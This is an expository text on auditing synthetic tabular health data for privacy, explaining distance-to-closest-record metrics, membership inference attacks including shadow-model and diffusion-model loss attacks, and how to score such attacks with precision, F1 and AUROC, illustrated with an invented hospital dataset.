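$$\mathrm{NNDR}(s,T)=\frac{d(s,x_{(1)})}{d(s,x_{(2)})}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the row lies among several similar patient records. A ratio near 0 means the row is much closer to one patient's record than to any other, which can happen when a generator copies an unusual record.

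The identical match share (IMS) is the proportion of the synthetic rows $S$ that equal some training record:

$$\mathrm{IMS}(S,T)=\frac{|\{s\in S : s\in T\}|}{|S|}.$$

*An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) warns that a match between a synthetic record and a real one does not prove memorization, because different people can have identical rows in a table with few columns. It also warns that finding no matches does not prove privacy.

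A toy version of the hospital's data has only two columns, age and sarcoidosis. The distance between two patients is their age difference in decades, plus 1 if only one of them has sarcoidosis. The five training patients are 48, 55, 62, 66 and 71 years old, and only the oldest, Ines, has sarcoidosis. The five held-out patients are 50, 58, 61, 69 and 78, and none of them has it. The generator produces five rows:

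| Synthetic row | Nearest training record | Second-nearest | NNDR | Nearest held-out record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46, no sarcoidosis | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| 53, no sarcoidosis | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| 59, no sarcoidosis | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| 68, no sarcoidosis | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 52, sarcoidosis | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.93 | 1.2 |

For example, the 46-year-old in the first row is a distance of 0.2 from the training patient aged 48 and 0.9 from the one aged 55. No row exactly matches a training record, so the identical match share is zero.

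### Three measures called DCR

Researchers use the name DCR for at least three summaries of these distances. The simplest is the average or median distance from synthetic rows to training records, without a baseline. In the toy table, the average is 0.44 and the median is 0.2. Researchers usually take a higher number to mean better privacy.

A second version is a pass-or-fail test against the held-out records $H$. It compares the 5th percentile of the distances, the value that 5% of them fall below:

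$$\text{pass if}\quad Q_{5\%}\{\mathrm{DCR}(s,T): s\in S\}\;\ge\; Q_{5\%}\{\mathrm{DCR}(h,T): h\in H\}.$$

Synthetic rows should be no closer to the training patients than other real patients are. With only five rows, the smallest distance can stand in for the 5th percentile. It is 0.2 for the synthetic rows and 0.1 for the held-out patients, because the held-out 61-year-old is only a year younger than a training patient. The toy table therefore passes on distance. It also passes on the ratio, where the smallest values are 0.22 and 0.20 respectively, and on identical matches, since neither group has any.

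The third version is the share of synthetic rows that are closer to a training record than to any held-out record:

$$\text{share}=\frac{1}{|S|}\,\bigl|\{s\in S : \mathrm{DCR}(s,T)<\mathrm{DCR}(s,H)\}\bigr|.$$

This is true of the first two rows of the toy table, so the share is 40%. If the generator has learned nothing about individuals and the two groups of real patients are the same size, the expected share is 50%. With twice as many training patients as held-out ones, about two thirds of the rows would be closer to a training record by chance. *CoRTeC* (2026) avoids this by comparing 6,513 held-out records with a random sample of 6,513 training records.

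*Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), a review from the synthetic-data company Gretel, states that a share of 50% or less means an attacker learns nothing about who was in the training set. The toy table contradicts this. Its last row has sarcoidosis, and Ines is the only training patient with the disease. If the generator can produce only diagnoses that appear in its training data, the row reveals that someone with sarcoidosis was in the training set. None of the distance checks detects this, because the row is closer to a 55-year-old without the disease than to Ines.

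### Why a bare distance rewards bad data

A more basic problem with an average distance reported without a baseline is that unrealistic records score well. Suppose the generator breaks down and makes all five synthetic patients 150 years old, without sarcoidosis. The average distance rises from 0.44 to 8.4, so by this measure the broken generator protects privacy about 19 times as well. Random noise also scores very well, because values drawn at random in a table with 40 columns almost never form a realistic combination, so nearly every row is far from every real patient.

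This also happens with real generators. In *Evaluating Privacy Metrics for Synthetic Tabular Data*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Wang (2024) measured the median distance for TabDDPM with two ways of encoding categories, and for PrivBayes, an older statistical generator, at four levels of differential privacy. On each of six public datasets, the version that reproduced single columns worst had the highest median distance. For a dataset of online news articles, TabDDPM had a 98% match on single columns and a median distance of 0.52 with one encoding, and a 6% match and a median distance of 3.49 with the other. The median distance therefore fails Wang's criterion that a good privacy metric should penalize random data, which is private but useless.

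Researchers still draw conclusions about privacy from distances alone. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) presents histograms of the distance from each synthetic row to its closest training record, for generators trained on as few as 30 records. Few of the distances were near zero, and the paper concludes that its method does not memorize or leak individual records. Without the same histogram for held-out records, readers cannot tell how these distances compare with those for people whose data was not used in training.

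### Tables that pass the test and still leak

The held-out baseline only partly fixes the problem with noise, because noise still passes the test. The test also doesn't show whether a realistic table that passes is safe. Yao and colleagues checked this with membership inference attacks, which use shadow models to learn how a record's presence in the training data changes a generator or its output.

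They started with three older generators: IndHist, which draws each column separately, Baynet, which models the dependencies between columns as a network, and CTGAN. They trained each on US census records, UK census records and a Portuguese bank's marketing records, which gave nine combinations of generator and dataset and more than 10,000 synthetic tables. In each combination, they attacked 100 unusual records that they expected to be vulnerable, using 1,000 shadow models, half of them trained on the target record.

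In seven of the nine combinations, every table passed a combined test that required passing on DCR, the ratio and identical matches. The other two combinations both used Baynet. On the UK census, 12% of its tables failed the combined test and 1.1% failed on DCR alone. On the bank data, 0.4% failed the combined test and none failed on DCR. Yet in most combinations the attack had an AUROC (0.5 is guessing) of at least 0.6 for a considerable fraction of the targets, and above 0.8 for some.

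The attack on the UK census tables worked about as well when Yao and colleagues left out the tables that had failed. This is weak evidence, because 88% of the tables had passed and stayed in the comparison. They found stronger evidence for Baynet on the US census, where average distance did not correlate with the attack's success on each target. At any given distance, the attack detected some records almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

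The targets were unusual people, so the attack might have made the leakage look more widespread than it was. Yao and colleagues therefore attacked all 1,000 training records in this last combination. The AUROC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, although every table had passed. Using any other percentile up to the 10th as the cut-off, instead of the 5th, made no difference.

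For diffusion models, the researchers trained ten copies of TabDDPM and ten of ClavaDDPM on data from a Czech bank and drew one table from each copy. All 20 tables passed the distance to closest record (DCR) test. The researchers then ran black-box and white-box versions of the strongest attacks available for such models on 200 members (records used in training) and 200 non-members per model. They measured the share of members that each attack identified without flagging any non-member. The black-box attack identified more than 5% on most of the tables and more than 10% (20 of the 200 members) on some tables from both models. The white-box attack identified more than 20% on all ten TabDDPM tables and on more than half of the ClavaDDPM tables.

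If a larger average distance meant less leakage, it would correlate negatively with attack success. Yao and colleagues found correlations of 0.47 with TabDDPM and 0.10 with ClavaDDPM for the black-box attack, and 0.11 and −0.03 for the white-box attack. The largest correlation is positive, but with only ten tables per generator, none of the four is clearly different from zero, and a moderate negative relationship remains possible. The pass rate is firmer evidence, because 20 tables passed even though the attacks found members in their training data. Changing the training settings so that leakage rises and falls is a more direct test of whether DCR follows it.

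### One rare value among forty columns

Yao and colleagues also looked into why the distance tests missed the most exposed record in their experiments with older generators. It belonged to the only person in the US census data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". When CTGAN was trained on this record, 92% of its synthetic tables had at least one row with that value, compared with none when it was trained without the record. The attack reached an AUROC of 0.94, but every table passed all the distance tests. The rows with the rare value were not the closest to the person's record, because they differed from it in other columns and the distance weighs all columns equally.

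A rare diagnosis can leak in the same way. Suppose only one of the hospital's 8,000 training patients has acromegaly, a growth-hormone disorder that can cause diabetes. The generator copies this diagnosis into the record of a synthetic 45-year-old man who is otherwise nothing like the patient. The diagnosis is one of 40 columns, so the nearest training record is that of some ordinary man of about 45, at an ordinary distance. But an attacker who knows that the patient is the only person at the hospital with acromegaly can conclude that the patient's record was in the training set. The attacker does not learn the patient's other values, since the rest of the synthetic record is invented.

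The Dutch record leaked from a GAN, but the mechanism does not depend on the type of generator. TabDDPM also picks each category from a fixed list. If the developer compiles that list from the training table, the output can contain only values that some training patient had. Sarcoidosis alone would not identify Ines in the full table, where about one patient in 100 has it, but her combination of type 1 diabetes, sarcoidosis and a small rural hospital might.

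A hospital could add a check for values that occur only once in the training data. Yao and colleagues point out that this would catch only one kind of leak, and that leaks through combinations of columns would need further checks, each designed by someone who had already thought of the problem. Some distance measures are even less sensitive to a rare diagnosis than theirs. The one in *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) leaves out categorical columns, so a diagnosis code would not affect it. That paper treats the distance as a first screening and also runs membership tests.

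### Tables built to pass

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, looked at twelve companies that sell synthetic data. Five did not offer differential privacy and relied on distance, ratio or identical-match tests to guarantee privacy. Ganev and De Cristofaro constructed tables that pass all three tests but obviously violate privacy.

A copy of the held-out records passes the test because the test then compares those records with themselves. In the toy example, the hospital could publish the records of its five held-out patients as "synthetic" and get a perfect result. This is possible because the test checks privacy only for the training patients.

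Another table contains a slightly altered copy of every outlier in the training data, plus a very large number of identical filler rows. The alterations prevent exact matches, and the filler rows keep the 5th-percentile distance high. In a less contrived table of 8,000 synthetic rows, almost 400 fall below the 5th percentile. The table could still pass if all of these were slightly altered copies of patients' records, as long as the other rows were far enough from the real ones. Copies of rare patients' records, which could harm those patients most, can easily fit within that 5%.

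Deleting synthetic rows that are too close to real ones can create a new privacy leak. With enough synthetic data, the deletions leave visible gaps around unusual patients, and an attacker can infer from the gaps where those patients' records lie in the data. Ganev and De Cristofaro demonstrated this in two dimensions and report that the attack doesn't scale to many columns unless the attacker targets specific records.

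The scores can leak information too. Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data by repeatedly querying a trained generator and its privacy tests and looking at the scores. They did this for five generators, none of them a diffusion model. Differential privacy in the generator did not prevent the attack, because the tests computed the scores from the real records without adding noise. A hospital is exposed to this attack if it lets outsiders test new tables against the real records, but not if it publishes one table and keeps the scores to itself.

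### What distance checks do detect

The best argument for these checks is that they detect copying with very little computation. Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*. They presented real records that the generator had never processed as if they were synthetic, then mixed in a growing share of training records to simulate leakage. A DCR score scaled from 0 to 1 rose roughly in proportion to that share. On Texas hospital inpatient data, it rose from 0.01 with no leaked records to 1 when all the records were leaked.

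They also overtrained a generator based on a language model until its error on unseen data had doubled. On the Texas data, only 1.6% of the generated rows were exact copies, but the DCR score rose from about 0 to 0.48. The distance detected near-copies that a count of exact copies would mostly have missed. The calculation took between 7 seconds and just over two minutes, depending on the dataset, whereas the shadow-model attacks on older generators need hundreds of training runs. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a data holder that releases new synthetic data every week from billions of records and has no time to train shadow models before each release.

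However, the results depend on the choice of distance. An earlier paper by Plasencia Palacios, Saccani and colleagues (2025), *Contrastive Learning-Based privacy metrics in Tabular Synthetic Datasets*, measured DCR in a space learned by a neural network to handle mixed columns better. On the Texas data, this version of DCR did not detect significant risk from an overtrained generator.

*Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data* (Fantino, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) compared the share version of DCR, the ratio and a third distance-based measure with four black-box attacks. The study used four generators, none of them a diffusion model, on three datasets with 30 random splits each. Attacks were generally more successful when the measures indicated higher risk. Mixup, which makes new rows by averaging pairs of real ones, did badly on both the measures and the attacks. But on a dataset of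 criminal defendants, the measures indicated a high risk for the generator TVAE, while the attacks hardly succeeded. TVAE's rows were crowded into only part of the real data's range. On the two smaller datasets, the scores also varied widely from run to run while attack success barely changed.

These findings conflict less with those of Yao and colleagues than they seem to. The attacks in the more favourable studies mostly look for synthetic rows that are close to the target, or unusually dense around it, so their results should agree with DCR, which also measures closeness. None used shadow models to learn other signs of membership, such as a rare value that appears in an otherwise dissimilar row. Agreement with these attacks shows that DCR can detect copying, but is weak evidence that it can detect other leaks. Several of the researchers who ran the Texas experiments work for Aindo, a company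 that sells synthetic data. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026), a later paper from the same company, describes DCR as efficient but not very sensitive to membership inference.

Wang also defends DCR as more reliable than DOMIAS, an attack that looks for places where synthetic records are unusually dense. DOMIAS performed close to chance on every generator, while DCR varied widely. But DCR varied with the quality of the data, and the thesis had no successful attack to compare it with. A white-box attack on TabDDPM also did no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.50. The thesis therefore supports DCR as a measure of similarity but doesn't establish whether it measures leakage.

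### Using a distance check

GovTech Singapore's guide *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis* calls distance measures and searches for duplicates "smoke tests", or quick checks for obvious faults. The invented hospital can run them each time it trains a generator. If someone has exported the wrong file, or the generator has trained too long and started copying real records, the distances will probably show it within minutes, before anyone spends days on shadow models.

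The hospital should compare the synthetic records' distances to training and held-out groups of equal size, with all of a patient's records in the same group. It should also look at the closest synthetic rows one by one, since a percentile of the distances can hide them. Suppose 30 synthetic rows are nearly identical to training records. If 28 of them describe common types of patient and have equally close matches among the held-out records, they are probably harmless. The other two may be copies of unusual patients' records, and the hospital should investigate them before it releases anything.

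A failed distance check is therefore a reason to investigate, though the cause may be poor coverage rather than copying, as with TVAE. Records that pass still need membership tests. A larger average distance is not a good reason for the hospital to choose one generator over another, since that generator may just be producing less realistic patients.

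## How a membership inference test works and how to score it

If a generator is trained on a clinic's table of HIV patients, anyone who learns that a person is in the table also learns that the person has HIV, even if neither the table nor the synthetic data has a column for it. Yan and colleagues therefore test for membership separately from attribute inference, which can only recover values that are in the table. *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection* (van Breugel, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes another example, in which an insurer checks its applicants against a hospital's synthetic cancer data. In *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data*, El Emam, Mosquera and Fang (2022) knew of no real-world attack of this kind on synthetic data.

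### The membership game

To test for membership leakage, the hospital attacks its own generator. In the version of the test that takes less compute, it trains the generator once, then combines the 8,000 training patients (members) and the 8,000 held-out patients (non-members) into one list. The attack uses this list and the synthetic table to give each patient a score, with higher scores for patients who seem more likely to be members. The hospital then compares the scores with the patients' actual membership.

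The other version concerns a single patient. Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, set it out roughly as follows, here with Ines as the target:

1. The tester draws 7,999 random patients, not including Ines.
2. A coin toss decides whether the last place goes to Ines or to another random patient.
3. The tester trains a generator on these 8,000 records and produces a synthetic table.
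4. The attacker, who has Ines's record and the synthetic table, guesses how the coin fell.

After many rounds, the share of correct guesses measures how exposed Ines is. This game gives a result for one patient and needs a newly trained generator in every round, whereas the game that needs less computation uses one trained generator and gives an average over thousands of patients.

### Flagging patients who have a close match

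The most common attack in papers on health records flags a patient as a member if at least one synthetic row lies within a set distance of the patient's record. It needs one trained generator, some held-out records and very little computation.

Yan and colleagues set the threshold at a Euclidean distance of 2. One of their datasets had more than 2,600 columns, all yes-or-no, so a distance below 2 there means that a synthetic row differs from the patient's in at most three columns. Their average patient had about 37 codes, so the attack would detect a patient with a long history only if the generator had almost copied the record. A patient with two or three common codes probably has a close match whether or not the generator trained on that record.

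An attacker who applies a single threshold to everyone can therefore mistake a typical record for one in the training set. To tell the two apart, the attacker needs to know how common records like the patient's are in the population.

### Comparing two densities

DOMIAS, the attack of van Breugel and colleagues, uses reference records for this. It fits one density model to the synthetic table and another to the reference records. A density model estimates how thickly records cluster around any given point. The score for a record $x$ is the ratio

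$$A(x)=\frac{p_{\text{syn}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

A 60-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and no unusual diagnoses has a record with a density of 50 in both the synthetic and the reference data, so his ratio is 1. Ines's record has a density of 0.6 in the synthetic data and 0.2 in the reference data, so her ratio is 3. An attack that used only the synthetic density would rank the man far above Ines and make rare patients appear safe. The ratio ranks Ines first because the generator produces patients like her three times as often as they occur in the reference data. The ratio also doesn't depend on the measurement scale. Converting HbA1c to a logarithmic scale, for example, changes both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

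Van Breugel and colleagues tested the attack on a private dataset of about 40,000 heart-failure patients, using synthetic data from TVAE, which is not a diffusion model. The attack was considerably more accurate for the minority of patients who took a certain type of blood-pressure drug than for the rest. Most of the older attacks did not reveal this group's greater risk.

The method needs plenty of reference data. In the main experiments, on housing records, the generator was trained on as few as 500 records, while the attacker had 10,000 reference records. Reference data from a somewhat different population still helped. A run took half an hour with a simple density model and two hours with a neural one. When the generator's training set was large, every attack tested fell to nearly 0.5 on AUROC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Success against a generator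 trained on 500 records is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work against one trained on 8,000.

A newer attack, Gen-LRA, also needs no knowledge of the generator. It estimates how likely the synthetic rows near a target's record are, and measures how much including that record changes the estimate. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) reports that Gen-LRA ranked first in more than twice as many runs as any competing attack. According to the dissertation *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models*, the benchmark covers 35 datasets and nine types of generator.

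### Shadow models and counting queries

Density attacks assume that membership shows up as too many synthetic rows near the target. With shadow models, an attacker can instead learn the signs of membership from examples. The attacker draws many training sets from the reference data, adds Ines's record to half of them, and trains a copy of the generator on each. Every copy produces a synthetic table, and the attacker knows which tables came from copies trained on her record. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the two groups of tables apart, then applies it to the table the hospital released.

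The classifier can't take in a whole table easily, so the attacker first has to summarize each one. Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *TAPAS*, a toolbox of privacy attacks, do this with counting queries aimed at the target. They pick a random subset $A$ of the columns and calculate the share of synthetic rows that agree with the target's record $t$ in all of them:

$$Q_A(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathbf{1}\left[x_a=t_a \text{ for every } a\in A\right].$$

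For Ines, one subset of columns might be type of diabetes, sarcoidosis and referring hospital. Tables from copies trained on her record might contain an average of two rows that match her in these three columns, while the other tables contain almost none. The classifier would then learn to treat such rows as a sign of membership, even if they differ from her record in the other 37 columns.

Houssiau and colleagues tested the queries on one unusual person in British census data, using a statistical generator with weak differential privacy. The attack had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for an earlier shadow-model attack that summarized tables by general statistics such as averages and correlations. Their attacker knew all 499 other training records.

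The main drawback is the time the test takes. Meeus and colleagues needed 1.5 to 6 hours per target, so testing everyone in a dataset of only 1,000 people would take up to 250 days. They therefore attack only the records most likely to be exposed, which they find by averaging each record's distance to its nearest neighbours in the real data. Choosing targets this way raised the measured AUROC by an average of 7.2 percentage points over earlier, less systematic choices.

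Each shadow training set should also be as large as the real one, which has 8,000 records, but the invented hospital has only 4,000 reference records. It would have to reuse records or test a generator trained on fewer patients.

A hospital that wants to know how much its generator leaks has good reason to test it with an attacker who knows the generator's architecture and training settings, even if few outsiders could carry out such an attack. *Finding Connections* (2026) accepts that attacks using only the synthetic data give a lower bound on what a better-informed attacker could find. Some researchers object that the better-informed attacker knows too much. *Synth-MIA* (2025) calls it unrealistic that TAPAS requires the architecture and training settings, and *Finding Connections* points out that a data holder can choose not to publish them. But Zamanlooy and colleagues found that many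 shadow-model attacks still work with the wrong settings.

### ReMIA: two training runs instead of 1,200

ReMIA, by Scassola and colleagues, changes the question to make the test cheaper. It asks which of two training sets a record came from. The hospital could run it like this:

1. It trains one generator on the 8,000 training patients and another, with the same settings, on the 8,000 held-out patients.
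2. Each generator produces a synthetic table.
3. A neural network learns to tell the rows of one table from those of the other, and training continues until its AUROC on these rows reaches 99%.
4. The hospital applies the network to the 16,000 real patients and measures how well it sorts them into their original groups.

Both groups are random samples of the same population, so they differ only by chance. If the network assigns real patients to the right group more often than guessing would, the synthetic tables must contain traces of the specific records used to train the generators. The two training sets can share some records, which gives each generator more data.

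Scassola and colleagues compared the methods on three public datasets, none of them medical, with 1,000 training records each. ReMIA scored above 0.5 in every repetition for 24 of 33 combinations of generator and dataset, compared with 22 for DOMIAS and 3 for a distance check. The version they used put the distance check at a disadvantage, because it can find leakage only if the synthetic rows are closer to the training records than real held-out records are. A shadow-model attack on the most unusual record detected leakage in 19 of the 21 combinations where they ran it, but an attack on a typical record did so in only 9.

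| Method | Generators to train | Extra real records, as a multiple of the training set | Computing time besides training generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to closest record | 1 | 1 | Under 0.2 seconds |
| DOMIAS, simple density model | 1 | 6 | About 3 seconds |
| ReMIA | 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 8 to 23 seconds |
| Shadow models, one target | 1,200 | 20 to 74 | 16 seconds to over an hour |

For a diffusion model, the number of generators matters most. TabDDPM took up to 84 seconds to train on 1,000 records and generate a table, so 1,200 runs would take up to 28 hours for one target. Scassola and colleagues did not run the shadow-model attack on TabDDPM. Its ReMIA scores on the three datasets were 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59. These suggest slight leakage on two of the datasets but don't show how exposed the most unusual people were.

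ReMIA is a poor guide to how much a generator leaks about the most unusual record. Its scores had a correlation of 0.91 with those of DOMIAS, but only 0.17 with those of the attack on that record. Scassola and colleagues also tested a generator made by their employer, the synthetic-data company Aindo. On Californian housing data, it scored 0.52 with ReMIA and 0.88 with the attack on the most unusual record. They published both scores, but a customer who saw only the first would think the generator leaked almost nothing.

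### Accuracy and the F1 score

To turn an attack's scores into decisions, the tester sets a threshold and flags everyone who scores above it as a member. Suppose an attack on the invented hospital's table flags 25% of members (its true-positive rate) and 10% of non-members (its false-positive rate). Its accuracy is the share of all people it classifies correctly, including the non-members it doesn't flag. With equal numbers of members and non-members, that is 57.5%.

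Papers on health records often report the F1 score instead, which combines two other quantities. Precision is the share of flagged people who really are members, and recall is another name for the true-positive rate:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

An attacker who ignores the synthetic data and answers "member" every time has a recall of 1. The precision is then $p$, the share of members among the candidates, so

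$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

Answering "member" every time gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the candidates are members. The attack in the example gets only 0.37, although its answers are informative and the constant answer is not. Yan and colleagues called their highest F1 of 0.276 a low risk, but 70% of their candidates were members, so answering "member" every time would have scored 0.82. An F1 of 0.276 doesn't show that the risk is low, because it could come from an attack that guesses at random and flags 17% of candidates, or from a serious leak in which the attack identifies 16% of the members without a single mistake.

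To make F1 easier to interpret, El Emam and colleagues argue that the share of members in the test should match the share a real attacker would meet, which is the number of training patients divided by the size of the population they came from. To check this, they simulated attackers who drew 1,000 random people from each of four populations. With the matching share, the hospital-style test gave nearly the same F1 as the simulated attack. For 5,000 records from Washington state hospitals, for example, the two values were 0.148 and 0.146.

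Part of this agreement is trivial because the attack on the Ontario COVID-19 table flagged practically everyone. The table had six columns, and the attack accepted a match with up to five differences. With 5,000 training records, its F1 was 0.105, almost exactly the 0.104 that the formula gives for labeling every record a member. The result confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence that the attack can detect leakage.

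They also propose a corrected score that subtracts the blind attacker's F1:

$$M=\frac{F_1-F_{\text{blind}}}{1-F_{\text{blind}}}, \qquad F_{\text{blind}}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

El Emam and colleagues treat $M$ values up to 0.2 as acceptable, a cut-off based on earlier practice. Synthetic versions of seven cancer trials scored between −1.42 and 0.05, and they concluded that the risk was acceptably small. But a negative score doesn't rule out a serious leak. If half the candidates are members, an attack that identifies 10% of the members with no false positives has an F1 of 0.18 and an $M$ of −1.45. They acknowledge that their results describe average performance, not the worst case. Replica Analytics, a synthetic-data company where some of them worked, partly funded the study.

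### How often an accusation is right

Precision depends heavily on how many of the candidates are members:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{TPR}\times p}{\text{TPR}\times p+\text{FPR}\times(1-p)},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The same attack, with rates of 25% and 10%, gives very different results in two groups of candidates:

| | Half are members | 1% are members |
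|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 16,000 | 800,000 |
| Members flagged | 2,000 of 8,000 | 2,000 of 8,000 |
| Non-members flagged | 800 of 8,000 | 79,200 of 792,000 |
| Precision | 71% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy | 57.5% | 89% |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| F1 of answering "member" every time | 0.67 | 0.02 |

The true-positive rate is the chance that the attack flags a randomly chosen training patient's record, here 25%. The false-positive rate matters to people outside the dataset. If the table contained HIV patients, 79,200 people would be falsely suspected of being in it. Precision is how confident the attacker should be that a flagged person is a member. In the first group, flagging Ines's record raises the probability that she is a member from 50% to 71%. In the second, it raises the probability from 1% to 2.5%, so she is still almost certainly not a member. The attack's 89% accuracy in the second group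 means little, since labelling everyone a non-member would be 99% accurate.

The share of members tends to be low when membership would reveal the most. An attacker who already knows that Ines is one of the hospital's 20,000 diabetes patients starts with a 40% probability that she is a member. The starting probability is lower for an attacker who doesn't know whether she has diabetes and would learn it from her membership, because that attacker has to consider a much larger population. The false-positive rate may also differ in that population, because the hospital measured it on other diabetes patients.

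Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, say that nearly all the literature on membership attacks ignores this. They recommend reporting precision and recall at several ratios of members to non-members, such as 1:2, 1:10 and 1:50. For example, they recalculated the results of published attacks on a model trained on Texas hospital records and concluded that even the stronger attack reached 95% precision for only one target in 8,000.

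Their own figures don't support this conclusion. They read from the published curve that the stronger attack found 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. With 30 non-members for every member, their formula gives a precision of 99.7%, meaning that almost every record the attack flags is a member's. The attacked model was a classifier, not a generator of synthetic data, but the calculation shows that an attack that finds few members isn't harmless if it hardly ever flags a non-member.

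*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore scores attacks by their true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Suppose a second attack on the hospital's table flags only 5% of members but just 0.1% of non-members. Its precision is 98% when half the candidates are members and 34% when 1% are. It finds a fifth as many members as the first attack, but the people it flags are far more likely to be members. Measuring such a low false-positive rate takes many held-out records. With 8,000 records, 0.1% is only eight people, so the estimate is rough.

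### Patients whom an average hides

AUROC doesn't require a threshold or depend on the share of members, but it can miss a severe leak. Suppose the generator exposes 80 of the 8,000 training patients so badly that they score higher than every non-member, while the other 7,920 are indistinguishable from non-members. The AUROC is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1, or 0.505, which is so close to the chance level of 0.5 that a hospital looking only at this number would conclude that nothing had leaked.

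The true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 10% is hardly more informative, at 10.9%. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack flags about 88 members and 8 non-members, which is eleven times as many members as guessing would find. Conversely, *ImpMIA* (2025) warns that an attack with a high AUROC may find no members at such low rates, because AUROC also counts success at false-positive rates too high to be useful in practice.

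To find out which patients are exposed, the hospital has to run the game for each patient separately. The usual set-up draws a new training set in every round, so even a single patient's score is an average over many training sets. Ines may be the only patient with her combination of diagnoses in one draw and have three very similar patients alongside her in the next, but the hospital will release synthetic data based on only one training set. In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) therefore keep the actual training set fixed. They train half of the generators on it, each from a different random start, and the other half on the same set with the target's record replaced.

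Guépin and colleagues counted a person as high-risk if the attack's AUROC was above 0.8 with the fixed training set. In US census data, the usual set-up rated 94% of these high-risk people as low-risk for Synthpop, a statistical generator, and 73% for Baynet. The study did not test a diffusion model, and its training sets had only 1,000 records. Guépin and colleagues suspect that the gap between the two set-ups is smaller in larger datasets, where an unusual person is more likely to remain unusual from one draw to the next.

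A hospital that can run only a few dozen of these tests has to choose which patients to test. Patients whose records are far from their nearest neighbours are a sensible start. When Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 records in one dataset, selecting patients this way found vulnerable people more often than random selection did, but it missed a significant proportion of them. The hospital should therefore also test some randomly chosen patients, and report each patient's result separately.

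## Membership inference tests built for diffusion models

The attacks in the previous section can test any generator. A diffusion model also gives a more direct signal of membership, because it tends to predict the noise added to its training records more accurately than the noise added to comparable records it wasn't trained on.

### From prediction error to a membership score

An attacker who has the model and Ines's record $x_0$ adds a known noise vector $\epsilon$ to the record and computes the loss at step $t$:

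$$\ell(x_0,t,\epsilon)=\left\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\ t\right)\right\rVert^2$$

A single loss is weak evidence of membership because a common patient's row may be easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it, and because the loss depends heavily on the noise the attacker draws. In *Winning the MIDST Challenge*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the noise draw using TabDDPM models trained on bank transactions. With one random noise vector at step 50, the loss separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.67. The best of 1,000 noise vectors for each model gave 0.73, but an attacker could not identify that vector without already knowing who the members were.

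The test's accuracy also depends on the diffusion step. At step 1,000 the AUROC was 0.50, because that much noise leaves almost nothing of the record. Most of the membership signal is at the lightly noised steps.

Wu and colleagues therefore use many losses at once and let a small neural network learn how to combine them. For the invented hospital, a white-box audit of this kind would have four steps:

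1. The tester trains several shadow models on some of the reference records and holds the rest back.
2. For each of these records, the tester computes the loss at seven light-to-moderate noise steps with the same 300 noise vectors, which gives 2,100 numbers per record.
3. A small network learns to predict membership from the 2,100 numbers.
4. The tester computes the same numbers for Ines with the hospital's own model, and the network turns them into a membership score.

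On TabDDPM, this raised the AUROC to 0.79. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the test identified 45% of members, compared with 25% for a single noise vector at step 50.

In the black-box version, the attacker trains a new diffusion model on the released rows and uses it to compute the losses. If the hospital's generator has produced rows unusually similar to Ines's, the new model will predict the noise added to her record a little better. The signal is weaker because some of it is lost in sampling the table and in training the second model.

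### Why a method for images did poorly on tables

Before this, one of the strongest attacks on diffusion models was SecMI, which Duan and colleagues designed for image generators in 2023. It doesn't use random noise. The attacker moves the record to a noisy version $\tilde x_t$ by repeatedly adding the noise that the model itself predicts, then takes one more step forward, $\phi$, and one step back, $\psi$. The score is the distance from the starting point:

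$$\text{t-error}=\left\lVert \psi(\phi(\tilde x_t,t),t)-\tilde x_t\right\rVert^2$$

SecMI is based on the idea that when a diffusion model adds noise to a record and then removes it, the result should be closer to the original if the model was trained on that record. But when Wu and colleagues tried SecMI on TabDDPM, it performed close to chance, worse than a test using the plain loss with one random noise vector.

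An experiment by Cheng and Bahmani (2025), in *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data*, suggests part of the reason. They trained TabDDPM on records of online shoppers and of credit-card customers. When they added up the t-errors over all columns, as SecMI does over the pixels of an image, the attack was again close to guessing. When they gave a neural network each column's error separately, the AUROC was 0.97 for the shoppers and 0.83 for the credit-card customers. Only a few columns had clearly larger errors for non-members, and adding up all the columns hid the difference. SecMI's use of a single path through the noise may be another weakness, since the results of Wu and colleagues varied so much from one noise vector to the next.

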